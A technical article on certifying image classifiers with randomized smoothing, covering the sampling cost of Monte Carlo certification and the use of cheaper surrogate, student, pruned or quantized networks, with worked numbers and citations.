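# Cheaper Networks as Substitutes for Sampling in Randomized Smoothing: What Certification Saves and What It Loses

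## How a smoothed classifier is certified and why it takes thousands of forward passes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs but often fail on photographs altered to fool them. Such an alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, can change the network's label even when it is too small for a person to notice. Many published defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones developed later. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of one input, up to a stated size, changes the label, so it holds against future attacks within that size too.

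Randomized smoothing produces such proofs for networks of any design, including large ones. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes a vote. The vote is more stable than the network alone, and its margin determines how large a perturbation the answer can withstand. The drawback is computing time, because a single certificate takes between a couple of thousand and a hundred thousand forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input. Several research groups have tried to reduce this time by replacing the sampling with a smaller network or a formula. Judging what is lost in the replacement requires knowing what the original procedure computes and what it uses its passes for.

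*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the current definitions of the attacker and the certificate. The attacker may move the input to any point within distance r of the original, a region called the perturbation ball. The attacker has full knowledge of the network and the input but cannot predict the noise drawn at test time. A certificate is a yes-or-no decision about one input and one r. It is sound if a yes guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. It need not be complete, so after a no, a harmful perturbation may or may not exist.

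Distance here means Euclidean (ℓ2) distance over all pixel values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

### The vote and the radius

The ordinary network is the base classifier, f. Fix a noise level σ and add to each coordinate of the input x an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. Running f on the result gives a label, and a fresh draw may give another. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to give:

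g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns this winning class on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that whenever p_A exceeds one half, g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

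Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A top-class probability of 0.84 therefore gives a radius of about 1σ, 0.977 gives about 2σ, and 0.5 gives zero.

The reason lies in how much two clouds of noise overlap. Move the input a short way and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the pictures in the new cloud could just as well have come from the old one. The labels that f gives to those pictures are fixed, so the vote can only drift. How fast it can drift depends on where the dissenting labels lie. Cohen and colleagues used an argument from hypothesis testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the worst arrangement. In that arrangement all the dissent lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. For the cloud to have a share p_A on the near side, the boundary must stand σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. A step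 of length d towards it leaves a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

which falls to one half exactly when d equals R. Take σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The boundary is 0.64 away; a step of 0.25 can lower the vote to 78% at worst, and only a step of 0.64 can bring it down to a tie.

The argument does not depend on the design of f, so the method works on networks too large for other proof techniques. For the same reason, the radius is conservative. For some base classifier with the same p_A, the smoothed prediction changes just beyond R, so no formula based on p_A alone can certify a larger radius, but the network being certified is seldom that worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g returns the same class everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

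Their full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The short formula replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. The two formulas agree when there are only two classes, but with more classes the short one can give a smaller radius, and, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, it gives no certificate once p_A is one half or less. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.46σ and the short formula gives no certificate. Cohen and colleagues accepted this loss because, in their experiments, the votes outside the top class tended to go to a single other class, which makes 1 − p_A a fair estimate of p_B.

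The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 150,000 pixel values, so at σ = 0.5 the noise has a typical length near 194, while the certified radii are below 2. A network trained only on clean photographs does poorly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images, using the same σ as in the later vote.

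### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice it has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, and works like this:

1. Run f on a small pilot batch of n₀ noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess for the winner.
2. Run f on a fresh batch of n noisy copies and count the votes, k, for the guessed class.
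3. Compute from k and n a lower confidence bound on that class's probability.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

This procedure, called Monte Carlo certification, needs two separate batches. The class that wins a batch tends to have a vote share slightly above its true probability, so a bound computed from the same votes would tend to be too high. A wrong guess in the pilot batch does little harm, because the guessed class then has a true probability of one half or less, the bound almost always stays below one half, and the procedure abstains. The scheme is still standard after seven years. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the perceptual hashes used for matching images, also draws two independent batches.

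The lower bound in step 3 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of the true probability p at which the chance of seeing k or more votes out of n is exactly α, the failure level. For any smaller p, that chance would be below α. In software, the bound can be computed in a single call as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. It is exact for counts of this kind and involves no large-sample approximation.

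With probability at least 1 − α over the noise drawn for an input, either CERTIFY abstains or g returns the stated class throughout the stated ball. This guarantee is pointwise, meaning it holds for each input separately, whatever distribution the inputs come from. It applies to g, the idealized vote over infinitely many noisy copies, which a user never runs.

The user runs PREDICT, which returns only a class. It draws n noisy copies of the input, takes the two classes predicted most often, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. If the test rejects that hypothesis at level α, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

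PREDICT needs much less computation than CERTIFY because it is easier to find which class leads the vote than to measure the size of its lead. If the top class gets 45 of 100 votes, the runner-up gets 15 and the other 40 are scattered over other classes, PREDICT can comfortably return the top class at α = 0.001, although CERTIFY would abstain. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT with 100 samples in 0.15 seconds per image. It returned the right label for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 samples, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that g classifies wrongly anyway.

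A certificate does not guarantee that PREDICT will return an answer. Near the edge of a certified ball, the top class's true share of the vote may be barely above one half. An attacker who moves the input there cannot change g's answer but can make PREDICT abstain most of the time, because a few hundred samples are too few to confirm such a narrow lead.

### How many samples a radius takes

The cost of a certificate comes almost entirely from step 3, and the most favourable case shows it best. Suppose f returns the same class on every one of the n noisy copies. The true p_A may well be 1 and the true radius infinite. A probability p would produce n votes out of n with chance pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound solves pⁿ = α, which gives p = α^(1/n). The certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), and no input can do better with n samples. For that to reach a radius of tσ,

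α^(1/n) ≥ Φ(t), that is, n ≥ ln α / ln Φ(t).

At α = 0.001 the formula gives these minimum sample sizes:

| Radius | p_A that the bound must reach | Samples, all in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 0.8413 | 40 |
| 2σ | 0.9772 | 301 |
| 3σ | 0.99865 | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 0.999968 | about 218,000 |

For large t, the number of samples required is close to ln(1/α) divided by 1 − Φ(t), the probability in the bell curve's tail beyond t. That tail shrinks faster than exponentially, so each additional σ of radius multiplies the number of samples by a larger factor. The factor is less than eight from 1σ to 2σ and more than forty from 3σ to 4σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

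Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 10⁵ samples, but their own formula gives roughly twice that. Even if all 100,000 samples return the same class, the certified radius is only 3.81σ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) likewise puts the maximum for this setting at about 3.8σ. The 10⁵ figure is right as an order of magnitude but too low to use as a sample budget.

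The failure level α has little effect by comparison. Sample size grows with ln(1/α), so cutting the allowed failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples. The large sample sizes come from having to distinguish a p_A of 0.9999 from one of 0.999, because the radius depends on how rare the dissenting votes are, and rare events take many samples to observe. Raising σ increases every radius in the table without requiring more samples, but it lowers accuracy because f then has to recognize objects through heavier noise.

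### One input with a 90% vote

Most inputs do not get a unanimous vote. Take one for which f returns the top class on exactly 90% of noisy copies. If p_A = 0.9 were known for certain, the radius would be Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28σ. With α = 0.001, the sampled certificate comes out as follows:

| Noisy copies | Votes for the top class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius | Radius lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
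| 100 | 90 | 0.775 | 0.76σ | 41% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 1.11σ | 13% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.890 | 1.23σ | 4% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ | 1% |

Every row uses the same network, image and vote share, so the last column shows only the loss from sampling error. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.38 with 100 samples and 0.61 with 10,000. Someone who needs protection up to 0.5 would have to reject this image with 100 samples but could accept it with 10,000.

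Sampling error also affects which inputs get a certificate. With 100 samples, the lower bound exceeds one half only if at least 66 get the same label, while with 100,000 samples 50.5% is enough. Using few samples therefore shrinks the certified radius of confident inputs and leaves those with a narrow majority without a certificate.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, give a rule of thumb for the middle of the range. On average, the bound lies about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) below p_A, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. The rule is accurate at 10,000 samples, where it gives 0.891 for the input above. At 100 samples it gives 0.807, which is too high to use for certification because the exact bound is 0.775.

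From this analysis and from tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Seferis and colleagues conclude that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. The reduction varies widely around that average. Going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the radius of the 90% input by 12% and that of a unanimous one by 35%, from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) had already objected to cutting n equally for every input because the radius declines unpredictably, and adaptive methods now choose n for each input.

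### Measuring a certified classifier

Three measures summarize the certificates over a test set. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies to at least r. Cohen and colleagues reported these values for ImageNet, in percent, with a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) as f:

| Noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
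| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

In the first column, accuracy falls as the noise gets heavier. The sudden zeros are due to the limited number of samples. With 100,000 samples, even a perfect network could not certify a radius above 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50.

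These are approximate certified accuracies because each certificate may be wrong with probability up to α. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that turns them into a proper lower bound, applied it to 500 ImageNet images, and found the difference negligible.

The certified ratio is the share of inputs that get a certificate at radius r, whether or not the predicted label is correct. It can be much higher than certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified ratio of 78.79% and a certified accuracy of 60.00% at r = 0, so nearly 19% of images get a certificate for a wrong label. Those certificates are still sound, because they guarantee only that the prediction will not change. At r = 0.5, the ratio is 54.65% and the accuracy is 47.62%. Reporting only the ratio makes a method look better than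 reporting its accuracy would, so methods have to be compared on the same metric.

The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test set, with R set to zero wherever the predicted label is wrong or the procedure abstains. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r. For instance, *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.800 for a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet whose certified accuracy falls from 55.4% at r = 0 to 34.6% at r = 1.5.

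Sun and colleagues make a strong case that the field should stop using this average. Because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on the sample size. On a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1, they compare a useless classifier that always returns the same class with one that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input. The useless classifier has the higher average with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). It stays ahead beyond 200 because its votes are unanimous, so every added sample increases its certified radius.

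They recommend certified accuracy at stated radii, or the whole distribution of p_A, instead of the average radius. This matters when substituting a network that needs less compute, because if p_A falls on hard images and rises on easy ones, the substitute could keep the same average radius while certifying fewer images.

### The bill in hours

Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100 pilot samples, n = 100,000 samples for the bound and α = 0.001, and later work has largely kept those settings as its reference point. On a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, or about 1.1 milliseconds per forward pass. A CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which takes about 42 hours per noise level at that rate, but only 500 ImageNet images.

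*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the same timing that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about nine weeks on one card. Newer hardware shortens this time, but larger networks lengthen it. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023), a survey, lists the computation needed for inference among the main obstacles to using the method, especially in systems that must respond immediately, such as autonomous vehicles.

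Some recent work uses fewer passes. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 for a ResNet-50, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate, and 10,000 for a larger vision transformer. If all 1,950 votes agree, the certified radius at α = 0.001 is at most 2.69σ, which is enough for the radii up to 0.75 that they study at σ = 0.5. Even the smaller budget takes 2,000 times the computation of an ordinary prediction.

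Park and colleagues attribute the heavy computation to the fact that CERTIFY estimates p_A from scratch for each new input. The hundred thousand votes it counts for one image are of no use for the next, and neither faster hardware nor a smaller n changes that. A network trained on such counts might carry some of that information over to new inputs.

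## What a cheaper network can replace, and which classifier the certificate then covers

The standard procedure runs f on many noisy copies of an input and counts the votes to get a label and a lower bound on p_A. A cheaper network can take over the voting, the estimate of p_A, or the whole procedure including the label. These choices save different amounts of computation and change which classifier the certificate covers.

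A student is a smaller network that replaces f. The user runs it on n noisy copies and applies the same bound and formula. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the guarantee still holds for each input separately and fails with probability at most α. But it covers the student's own smoothed classifier, not the original g, so the user has to take predictions from that classifier too. The number of passes stays the same, so a student ten times faster than f cuts the computing time tenfold.

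Certificates for the original network do not carry over to the student, however similar the two are. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about networks that have been pruned (some weights removed) or quantized (weights stored with fewer bits). The original guarantees may not hold for the modified network, so it needs its own certificates. The paper's method reuses results from the original network to produce them up to 4.1 times faster than starting from scratch.

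A surrogate can instead keep f and g and replace only the sampling used to estimate p_A. It reads the clean input once and predicts the share of votes the top class would receive from a large batch of noisy copies. A small vote by g still determines the label. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) use this method in *Accelerated Smoothing*, with 100 noisy copies for the label, and write, "We are not eliminating the smoothed classifier". The certificate still covers g, but its radius depends on a prediction instead of a count. On about a fifth of their CIFAR-10 test images, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one.

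Replacing g altogether saves the most computation. A single network, q, outputs both the label and the estimate of p_A from one pass over the clean input, as the surrogate of Park and colleagues does. After training and calibration, f never has to run again.

| What the cheaper network replaces | Where the label comes from | What the certificate covers | Passes per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
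| Nothing | Vote of f | g | 2,000 to 100,000 of f |
| f (student) | Vote of the student | The student's smoothed classifier | 2,000 to 100,000 of the student |
| The estimate of p_A | Small vote of f | g | 50 to 100 of f, 1 of the surrogate |
| g, label included | One pass of q | g, but not q | 1 of q |

In the last row the user gets answers from one classifier and a certificate for another.

### A certificate for g and an answer from q

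Whether that mismatch matters depends on what an attacker can do with it. Four premises describe the situation:

1. The theorem bounds g around x: g returns the same class at every point closer to x than R.
2. At x itself, q returns the same class as g.
3. An attacker moves the input to x', which is less than R away from x.
4. The user runs q on x' and acts on the answer.

Therefore g(x') equals g(x), which equals q(x). But the user receives q(x'), which the premises don't determine. It would equal q(x) only if q also agreed with g at x', and the second premise covers only x.

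Park and colleagues support the second premise with a proof that, when their calibrated radius is positive, q's label at x matches g's with a stated probability, and that g then keeps this label throughout the ball. This is better than assuming that the two networks agree, but it gives no bound on q anywhere except at x.

Suppose q matches g exactly, including its probabilities, except in a tiny region at a distance of 0.01 from each natural image, where q returns a wrong class. These regions contain no natural images, so q and g agree on every test image, and a calibration set of natural images shows no error and leads to a safety margin of zero. If the radius at x is 0.82, that radius is correct for g, but an attacker who knows q can change q's answer by moving the image 0.01. No measurement on natural images can distinguish this q from one without flaws.

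The example is artificial, but the flaws are not unusual, because q is an ordinary network that runs once, without noise, which is the kind of network smoothing was supposed to protect.

By learning to imitate a smooth function, q may have become smooth itself, and there is some evidence for this. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, retrained a ResNet-50 for one epoch with a penalty on its gradient, so that a single pass would approximate the average over Gaussian noise. They then attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the size of the perturbation needed to push the correct class out of the network's top five. With one attack, the median was 1.07 for the retrained network, 1.21 for a conventionally smoothed one and 0.86 for an undefended one. With another, the medians were 2.76, 2.68 and 1.03. The retrained network was therefore harder to fool than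 the undefended one and roughly as hard to fool as the smoothed one.

These figures are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The two attacks' figures already differ by more than a factor of two on the same network.

Campbell and colleagues nevertheless describe their network as certified with a single query. They computed its radii by running CERTIFY with 1,000 noisy copies per image on ImageNet, taking the label from one clean pass and counting how many noisy copies received the same label. Such a radius covers the smoothed version of the retrained network. They therefore certified the network as a student but propose deploying it in place of g, a use the certificate does not cover. They also derive a radius from the gap between the two highest class probabilities, but the proof requires those probabilities to be exact Gaussian averages,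 which the network only approximates.

### How close q would have to stay to g

A bound on the difference between q and g would repair the argument, provided that it held at every point of the ball. The derivation uses a property of smoothed probabilities. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that after the transformation Φ⁻¹, the smoothed probability of a class is Lipschitz, meaning that it cannot change faster than a fixed rate per unit of distance. Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, state the rate for noise level σ, which is 1/σ. Write g_A(x') for the probability that f returns class A on a noisy copy of x'. At distance d from x, it is at least the worst-case share given earlier:

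g_A(x') ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

Now suppose that q's class probabilities sum to one and lie within η of g's throughout the ball. Then q gives class A a probability of at least g_A(x') − η. If this is above one half, no other class can beat A, so q returns A. It is therefore enough that g_A(x') exceeds 1/2 + η. Combining this with the inequality above gives

d < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/2 + η)).

Inside that distance, q's label cannot change. With η = 0 the formula reduces to the usual radius.

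When σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and η = 0.05, q's label is stable out to a radius of 0.76, compared with 0.82 for g, because Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126. Here an error of five percentage points reduces the radius by only 0.06.

That calculation treats p_A as known, however, and a user who runs only q does not know it. The user sees q's own estimate, and p_A could be lower than this by η. Replacing p_A with the estimate minus η gives the radius that a single pass could support. For σ = 0.5:

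| η | Radius if g's p_A is known to be 0.95 | Radius if only q's estimate of 0.95 is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The error counts twice in the last column, once at x and once at x'. It reduces the radius most where g gives one class a probability near 1, because Φ⁻¹ is steep there. With η = 0.05, even an input to which q assigns probability 1 gets a radius of only 0.76.

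An η of a few hundredths would still leave useful certificates, but any η is hard to establish. It has to hold at the worst point of the ball, while test error is an average over a test set of natural images, none of them attacked. An average error of 0.001 could mean an error of 0.001 on every input, or an error of 1 on a thousandth of the inputs and 0 on the rest.

Testing q at random points around each image as well would achieve very little in high dimensions. Suppose that q is wrong at every point that lies more than a tenth of the radius away from x in one particular direction. An attacker who knows the direction can reach this region with a perturbation just over a tenth of the radius. In two dimensions, a random point of the disc would land there 44% of the time, and a few tests would expose the problem. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, the chance is about one in 70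 million per random point. For an ImageNet photograph, it is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, describes the same asymmetry, in which harmful perturbations are easy to compute but rarely turn up by chance.

Covering the ball systematically is no better, because placing a test point within half a radius of every point in the ball takes at least 2^d test points, where d is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet photograph, 2^d has more than 45,000 digits. Training q on noisy images does not solve the problem either, because the noisy copies lie far outside the small ball to which the attacker is limited.

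A known limit on how fast q changes could supply η, but q would then no longer need g. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as the ability to establish robustness by computation on the deployed model, and the networks in their tutorial meet that definition in one pass. Their designers constrain every layer so that the scores change by at most L times the distance the input moves. The certified radius is then the gap between the two highest scores, divided by L√2. Even a large gap does not prove robustness if L is unknown. For an ordinary trained network, multiplying the layers' separate limits usually gives an L so large that the radius is close to zero, and the standard attention layers in transformers have no finite limit.

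The constraint also lowers accuracy. For ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues quote 41.2% certified accuracy for the best Lipschitz-constrained network in their comparison, against 56.1% for their smoothed ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ and the smoothed result carries a sampling error, but the gap explains why people keep looking for ways to smooth with less computation instead of switching to networks that certify in one pass.

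### Keeping the label with a small vote

A simple way to avoid the mismatch is never to take the label from q. The user instead runs f on 50 to 100 noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label. That label comes from g, up to sampling error, and the theorem bounds g at x'. The surrogate is used only to estimate the radius.

The vote then accounts for nearly all of the remaining passes. Zargarbashi and colleagues use a majority of 50 noisy copies for the label and one more pass for the certificate. This cuts their certification step from 1,950 passes to one and the full count from 2,000 to 51, a 39-fold reduction. With 100 copies for the label and a reference budget of 100,000, the reduction would be close to a thousandfold. Most of the reduction therefore remains, but a system that can run only one pass per input cannot use this remedy.

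A vote over a small number of noisy copies is also less reliable than g near the edge of the certified ball. The following figures assume the earlier input, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and a radius of 0.82, as well as two classes and the worst arrangement of incorrect labels. PREDICT with 100 copies and α = 0.001 needs 67 votes for one class. If an attacker moves the input by 0.5, the correct class's expected share of the vote is still 74%, and PREDICT abstains about 5% of the time. At 0.7, the expected share is 60% and PREDICT abstains 92% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it would abstain only about 0.2% of the time at that distance. A plain majority vote over 50 copies never abstains, but at 0.7 it returns the wrong class about one time in twelve.

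How much this matters depends on the consequences of abstaining. Sending a doubtful image to a person for review may be acceptable, but getting no answer is a problem for a vehicle. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues found an abstention rate of 12% with 100 copies and 4% with 1,000. Where forced abstention is a concern, they suggest certifying a smaller ball, inside which the winning class keeps a fixed lead. With two classes, the formula from the previous subsection gives this ball's radius if η is the winner's required excess over one half. A 100-copy vote returns an answer at least 99% of the time when the winning class's true share is 0.77 or more. Requiring that share throughout the ball shrinks the radius from 0.82 to 0.45.

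The small vote does not solve the problem that a deployed system usually receives only the attacked image x' and never sees the original x. Monte Carlo certification handles this case because its guarantee holds for any input, natural or not. If the radius at x' is larger than the greatest distance the attacker could have moved the image, then x lies inside the ball and g gives both points the same label. A surrogate has no such guarantee, because its safety margin comes from errors on natural images, and an attacker can search for a point where the label has changed and the surrogate overstates p_A. Attacked inputs do not follow the distribution that produced the calibration set, and Zargarbashi and colleagues design their calibration to account for this mismatch. Using g for the label therefore protects the answer around an input that the system certified while it was clean, but it does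 not validate a radius that the surrogate computes on an altered input.

### The distance between a certificate and a secure system

A certificate has limits even when the certified and deployed classifiers are the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their main point is that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Papers usually present it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the original input is clean and its label correct. An altered image that the classifier gets wrong can therefore have a valid certificate of its own.

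Cullen and colleagues give the example of another useless constant classifier, which returns one class with probability 0.75 for every input, so every image receives a certificate. They conclude from such cases that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input, and that only the absence of a certificate is reliable enough to act on.

That conclusion is too strong if the attacker's budget is known. When the radius at the received input exceeds the budget, no attack within the budget can have changed the label, and they grant that the prediction stays constant in this case. But defenders seldom know the budget in practice, and without it the objection is serious. Even with a known budget, the inference fails for a system that takes its labels from q, because the constant prediction is guaranteed for g.

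Their other arguments concern problems that no radius covers. Rotating or shifting a picture can change almost every pixel value, so the altered picture may lie far outside a Euclidean ball even though it looks harmless. An attacker who can see the radii learns where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also warn of "security theater", in which operators who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other protections, but they do not test this prediction about behavior. They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to mislead people who do not know its conditions.

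They also point out that the noisy passes are independent, so they can run in parallel on as many graphics cards as are available. An operator with enough hardware can therefore get a standard certificate quickly, although the total amount of computing stays the same. This weakens the case for substitution when the goal is to reduce delay, but not when it is to reduce computing.

Cullen and colleagues' last concern is the software. Most certification code comes from research projects, and a correct theorem gives no protection if the program departs from its assumptions. They compare the problem to one in differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals. Researchers in that field found attacks that exploited floating-point rounding, which the idealized proofs had left out. Cullen and colleagues recommend shared, open libraries whose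 developers check both the code and the proofs. Such an audit would also have to establish which network produces the label that users receive, since replacing g with q changes the deployed classifier but not the theorem.

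## Smoothing a smaller network and certifying it again

A student may be a pruned or quantized copy of f, a smaller network trained from scratch, or one trained to reproduce f's outputs (distillation). CERTIFY still needs as many noisy copies of the input, so a student saves time only if each forward pass is faster.

The radius now depends on how often the student returns the top class on noisy copies. If f returns it on 95% of copies and the student on 92%, the radius falls from 1.64σ to 1.41σ, and more sampling cannot recover the difference. A student is useful only if it classifies noisy images nearly as well as f does.

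### How much accuracy a smaller network keeps

On CIFAR-10, network size matters little under ordinary noise training. Ugare and colleagues smoothed two residual networks at σ = 0.5 and tested them on 500 images. The 20-layer network was 67.8% accurate and the 110-layer network 66.2%, and the smaller one needs about a sixth of the arithmetic. The gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra 90 layers help.

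Larger networks benefit more from more elaborate training. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) trained the same two sizes with SmoothMix, a method that discourages overconfident predictions. At σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.522 for the 20-layer network and 0.550 for the 110-layer network. The gap between network sizes was larger on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 needs a little under half the arithmetic of a ResNet-50, but its average radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.653, which is 18% lower than the ResNet-50's 0.799.

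Pruning a large network can preserve more. *HYDRA* (2020) describes a pruning method that chooses which weights to remove by their effect on robust training, instead of removing the smallest. It reports these figures, in percent, for a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10, smoothed and certified again after pruning. The first number in each pair is accuracy on unaltered images, and the second is certified accuracy at one fixed perturbation size.

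| Weights removed | Smallest weights removed | Weights chosen by robust training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.7 / 63.3 | 85.7 / 63.3 |
| 90% | 82.3 / 61.0 | 85.6 / 63.0 |
| 95% | 80.3 / 59.9 | 84.5 / 62.5 |
| 99% | 65.1 / 49.1 | 78.2 / 56.0 |

Removing nine-tenths of the weights lowers certified accuracy by 0.3 points. This kind of pruning reliably reduces storage, but it does not make a pass ten times faster. The removed weights are scattered through the network, and a graphics card still multiplies by the zeros left in their place unless its hardware and software can skip them, so the time saved depends on the machine.

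Quantization has a more direct effect on speed, at least on hardware built for whole-number arithmetic. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) converted networks from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers and certified them on an ordinary desktop processor. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies took 55.8 seconds instead of 194.4, a 3.5-fold speedup. The speedup was 5.4-fold on Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs in 101 categories. Certified accuracy stayed close to the full-precision networks' accuracy, with mild losses in a few cases. On an iPhone 11, the full-precision network needed more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image.

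Some of these devices cannot handle fractions, so Lin and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with a version that takes only whole-number steps and proved a matching robustness theorem. They decided against storing ordinary Gaussian noise in rounded form because they thought the rounding error would invalidate the guarantee, but the guarantee seems to hold anyway. When pixel values are whole numbers, adding rounded noise produces the same picture as adding the exact noise and rounding the sum. The rounding then counts as the first step of the base classifier, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers any base classifier.

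### Reusing the original network's votes

A developer who wants to ship a compressed network usually tries several versions and has to certify each one. Most of those versions give the same label as f on nearly every noisy image. Incremental Randomized Smoothing, the method of Ugare and colleagues, uses this similarity to certify a compressed version with fewer passes:

1. Certify g in the usual way with n noisy copies. Store the winning class, the lower bound on p_A, the label that f gave to each copy, and the random seeds that generated the noise.
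2. Regenerate m of the same noisy copies from the seeds, run the student on them, and count how often its label differs from the stored one.
3. From that count, compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, ζ, on the probability that the two networks disagree on a noisy copy.
4. Subtract ζ from the stored bound on p_A. If the result exceeds one half, return the stored class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound − ζ). Otherwise abstain.

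The subtraction is valid because the student can fail to return class A in only two ways. Either f failed to return A on that copy, or the two networks disagreed. The chance of one or the other is at most the sum of the two chances, so

P(student returns A) ≥ p_A − ζ.

This is a worst case because the method subtracts every disagreement as a lost vote, including those on copies where the student returns A and f did not.

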